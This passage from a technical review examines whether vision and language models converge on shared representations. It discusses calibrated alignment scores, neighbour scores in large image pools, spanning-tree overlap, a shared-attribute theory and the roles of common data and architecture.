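Suppose that one layer of a small language model scores 0.40 against a chance level of 0.10, and another scores 0.25 against 0.20. In a larger model, the first layer scores 0.50 against 0.10 and the second 0.45 against 0.40. The best score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, but the highest chance level rises from 0.20 to 0.40. If the highest chance level serves as the threshold, the calibrated maximum falls from 0.25 to 0.17. The first layer's score, calibrated against its own chance level, rises from 0.33 to 0.44.

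The table gives results for centred kernel alignment in four families of language models. Each number is the rank correlation between a model's size and its best alignment with a vision model, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration preserved the trend only in Pythia, the one family whose original scores grew faster than the chance level. When Shi and colleagues compared only middle layers, or only last layers, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

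But their explanation is incomplete. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum should have preserved the LLaMA-1 trend, but this also reversed the trend, to −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contribute only three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant.

Even the trend that survives calibration can depend on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before comparing vectors. Without the clipping, the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for centred kernel alignment and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score.

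### Neighbours among millions

With only 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours may not resemble it much. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original images and captions as queries but searched for their neighbours in far larger pools. In a pool of 15 million, the score between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1. Two models of the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large pools. The cross-modal score also held steady when k was set to 1% of the pool's size.

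A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, but identical representations would share their neighbours in a pool of any size. Koepke and colleagues illustrate the effect of pool size with cars. In a small pool, both models may have the same vehicle as their nearest neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large pool, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make.

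The advantage of better language models also depended on the scale. It disappeared at k = 10 in a pool of one million and returned when k was 1% of the pool. In the original setup, recent language models no longer followed the 2024 trend when Koepke and colleagues ranked them by reasoning benchmarks. The trend partly continued when they ranked the models by tests closer to next-word prediction. They kept the vision model fixed, and that model may have limited how far alignment could rise.

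Shi and colleagues object that keeping k at 10 in a larger pool changes what the score measures, because the ten nearest neighbours are then closer. They measured how fast the score fell as the pool grew from 256 to 16,384 images. If two representations were unrelated, doubling the pool would halve the score. Instead, it reduced the typical score by about a third for vision–language pairs and by about 14% for pairs of vision models. The score barely changed for small Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds.

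These rates help to separate the theories. Shi and colleagues conjecture that, as the pool grows, the score tends to 1 if the two representations agree on short distances up to a local change of scale. It levels off between 0 and 1 if they differ by some other smooth, invertible map, such as a stretch along one axis, and tends to 0 if one model separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. A linear map would produce the Pythia result. The score between vision and language keeps falling, which suggests that each modality preserves distinctions that the other discards, such as pose or make. The conjecture has not been proved, and measurements on a finite pool can't establish the limit.

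Koepke and colleagues also looked for the structure that vision and language share, using ImageNet photographs with generated captions of up to 500 words. They ranked all pairs of images by distance in each model and correlated the rankings between models. The correlation between a vision model and a language model was only 51–58% of that between two vision models. With centred kernel alignment, which depends mostly on a few strong directions, the figure was 83–92%. Keeping only the three strongest directions in each model gave a rank correlation of 0.75, and adding the remaining directions lowered it to 0.55. Agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

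Koepke and colleagues take this as evidence that the modalities share broad categories but organise the details differently. One of their own results fits this interpretation poorly. Within single ImageNet classes, where only details distinguish the images, vision–language pairs agreed 77–85% as much as pairs of vision models did. The modalities therefore share some details, even if the very nearest neighbours differ.

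### Shared links without shared distances

You and colleagues point out that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, whereas centred kernel alignment is global and uses them. To separate the two changes, You and colleagues built a global score that ignores distances. For each model, they computed the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and then counted the links that two models' trees share.

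After calibration, this overlap generally rose with model size, much as the neighbour score did. Across the 204 pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that models share global structure as well as local neighbourhoods.

They then added distances to both scores. If two models place a linked pair at distances d and d′, each relative to the model's own scale, the link counts only

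exp(−|log d − log d′| / t)

A mismatch of about 10% reduces a link's weight to 0.37 when t = 0.1, but a mismatch of 1% is enough when t = 0.01.

| Tolerance t | Share of neighbour score that remains | Share of tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The growth with model size also flattened as the tolerance shrank. If the distances had been equal, every score would have stayed at 100%. The result at the strictest tolerance alone would exaggerate the failure, because two models whose distances always matched to within 5% could still score near zero there. The result at t = 0.1 is better evidence of a sizeable mismatch.

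The claim about global structure is less secure. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because replacing a longer link with that one would shorten the tree. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that vision and language models share, so the tree score largely repeats the neighbour score for k = 1. But a high share was almost inevitable, because nearest-neighbour links also make up about 85% of every tree. The other links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in at least 93% of model pairs. Some global structure is therefore shared, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the amount shared grows with model size.

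They also tested whether one model's distances are an increasing but nonlinear function of the other's. A straight-line fit between the two sets of squared distances left a large discrepancy, and allowing any increasing curve typically explained only another 0.04% to 0.12% of it. The models therefore differ in which distances are longer, not just in the scale of the distances.

### Sums of shared attributes

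Models could share neighbours but not distances if they recognise the same attributes and weight them differently. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that each vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few directions, one for each attribute of the input, such as "dog" or "beach". If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two inputs is approximately

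Σₐ mₐ(x) mₐ(x′)

where the sum runs over the attributes that x and x′ have in common, and mₐ(x) is the weight of attribute a in input x. The attributes belong to the inputs and are the same for every model, but the directions and weights depend on the model.

Shared attributes determine neighbours only if the weights don't vary too much. A dog on a beach shares its object with a dog in snow and its place with an umbrella on a beach. If a model gives objects a weight of 2 and places a weight of 1, the dot products are 4 and 1, so the dog in snow is closer. If the weights are swapped, the umbrella is closer. When the largest weight is at most twice the smallest, one input is certain to be closer to the query than another only if it shares more than four times as many attributes with the query. Bangachev and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind that also allows for noise and for directions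 that aren't exactly perpendicular.

To test the idea, they took 30 representations from text, image and combined image–text models. For large language models, they used a fixed middle layer to avoid searching over layers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each representation, a network that approximates every vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary (here, 32 to 128 out of 16,384). They then compared neighbours using only the weights on those directions.

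On captioned photographs, these sparse weights agreed more across models than the original vectors did, with few exceptions, and the gain was largest between modalities. Under the best one-to-one matching between two models, paired directions also correlated far more strongly than they did after shuffling. However, Bangachev and colleagues discarded directions active on more than 10% of inputs, and they also found that subtracting each model's average vector increases alignment. Part of the gain may therefore come from removing what all inputs have in common rather than from separating attributes.

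In this proposal, "linear" describes how each model builds its vectors, not a map from one model to another. The proposal explains why models might share neighbours without sharing distances. It leaves open why different training methods should find the same attributes, which the other theories are meant to derive.

### Results and predictions side by side

| Theory | Prediction | Result so far | Test still needed |
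|---|---|---|---|
| Shared PMI kernel, or agreement up to a rotation | Equal distances, apart from scale, and equal neighbours in a pool of any size | Existing vision and language models have neither | Estimate co-occurrence in real images and texts, and compare it with the kernels of models trained on them |
| Linear identifiability | A good linear fit, with neighbours free to differ | Retrained language models fit only partly | Fit the map on many more inputs than dimensions, and measure how close the models' log-odds are |
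| Agreement up to a recoding | The same distinctions, with no particular geometry | Neighbour scores neither support nor contradict it | Check whether models discard the same distinctions |
| Shared attributes | Similar neighbours, with distances free to differ | Fits the overall pattern | Check whether models without common data or design find the same attributes |

The models violate the theorems' premises, so the first row does not refute the theorems. It does mean that those theorems alone do not describe the models that Huh and colleagues compared. The theorem on linear identifiability also does not cover vision–language pairs. Recoding theorems are compatible with any neighbour score, so scores above chance need a further cause, such as a tendency of networks to give similar inputs similar vectors.

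Shi and colleagues have begun one test of the co-occurrence account, comparing two contrastive objectives that, in an idealised world, should produce the same ordering of distances but different distances. In simulations that met the premises, 94 of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the whole ordering of the test distances after about 17 billion (2³⁴) examples. In ordinary image networks trained on 500,000 images, none of the 64 pairs met the criterion for agreement, even for neighbours. Bangachev and colleagues add that models such as CLIP also learn the temperature, so their optimal kernel is no longer PMI plus a constant.

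### Common data and common designs

Models may also agree because they learned from the same material in similar ways. Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo were all trained on overlapping web text, according to *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026). Every model in the benchmark of 204 pairs is a transformer. Koepke and colleagues expect overlapping internet data to produce broad agreement on categories.

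Untrained networks can also score highly on measures of agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems. Untrained versions of the models had an average centred kernel alignment of 0.864, against 0.612 after training, and a neighbour overlap of 0.592, against 0.435. The untrained versions may score highly because they pass on properties of the text, such as its length. Shuffling does not correct for this, because it removes the effect of the shared input along with any learned agreement.

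The study attributes a substantial part of the observed agreement to architecture. That is plausible, but training changes the vectors, so the agreement that remains afterwards could have a different source. The result also depends on the measure. Untrained models scored near zero in the study of displacement geometry, which compares displacements between vectors. Agreement between a caption and a photograph is also hard to explain as the passing on of properties of the text.

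Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied common causes directly. They trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and controlled the share of training examples that both networks saw. Centred kernel alignment generally rose with that share in both image classifiers and small language models.

To separate the effect of tasks from that of data, one experiment used images that each contained a coloured shape and a digit. Both networks in a pair saw the same images, but the overlap between their tasks varied from pair to pair. At one extreme, one network learned shapes and the other digits, and at the other, both learned every combination of shape, digit and colour. Alignment rose as the tasks overlapped more, so common data is not the only cause. But the networks with identical tasks also had the most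 detailed labels, with 800 classes instead of 8 or 10, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of sharing a task from the effect predicted by the multitask hypothesis, that more demanding tasks bring representations closer even when the networks don't share them.

Models with the same design and data can still disagree if training leaves the geometry of their representations undetermined or selects different features. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of linear autoencoders that differed only in their random initialisations and in which samples they drew from one distribution. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs at any finite sample size met a strict criterion for centred kernel alignment. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably at 4,096 samples and above. Balestriero and LeCun changed alignment with vision by pairing the same captions differently.

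In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment, with a common source but no common text. They generated sentences in two artificial languages that have no words in common. Each sentence starts as one abstract symbol, which rules expand step by step into 16 words. The languages use the same rules for the early steps but different rules for the later ones. Two sentences are translations of each other if their early steps are the same.

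Doshi and colleagues trained one transformer on each language. A sentence and its translation had similar neighbours in the two models, most clearly in the middle layers, and the similarity was stronger when the languages shared more levels. According to the theory behind the experiment, an ideal model predicts the next word by first inferring the abstract symbols from the words it has read, then working back down to a specific word. The middle layers hold the shared symbols along with language-specific details the model still needs, so agreement peaks there but stays incomplete.

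The two transformers had the same architecture and objective, but these alone don't explain the similarity. In models trained on both languages, the similarity was low when the training set was small, and it grew as the models learned the rules. However, the languages share their upper rules by design, and Doshi and colleagues only suggest that photographs and captions are related in the same way.

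Even within a single model, representations of two languages can have similar neighbours without sharing coordinates. Doshi and colleagues trained a linear readout to recover a shared symbol from sentences in one language, then applied it to the other. The readout transferred only if the model's training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Halving the share of mixed sentences roughly doubled the amount of training data the model needed. Without any mixed sentences, the readout did not transfer well, however much data the model was trained on.
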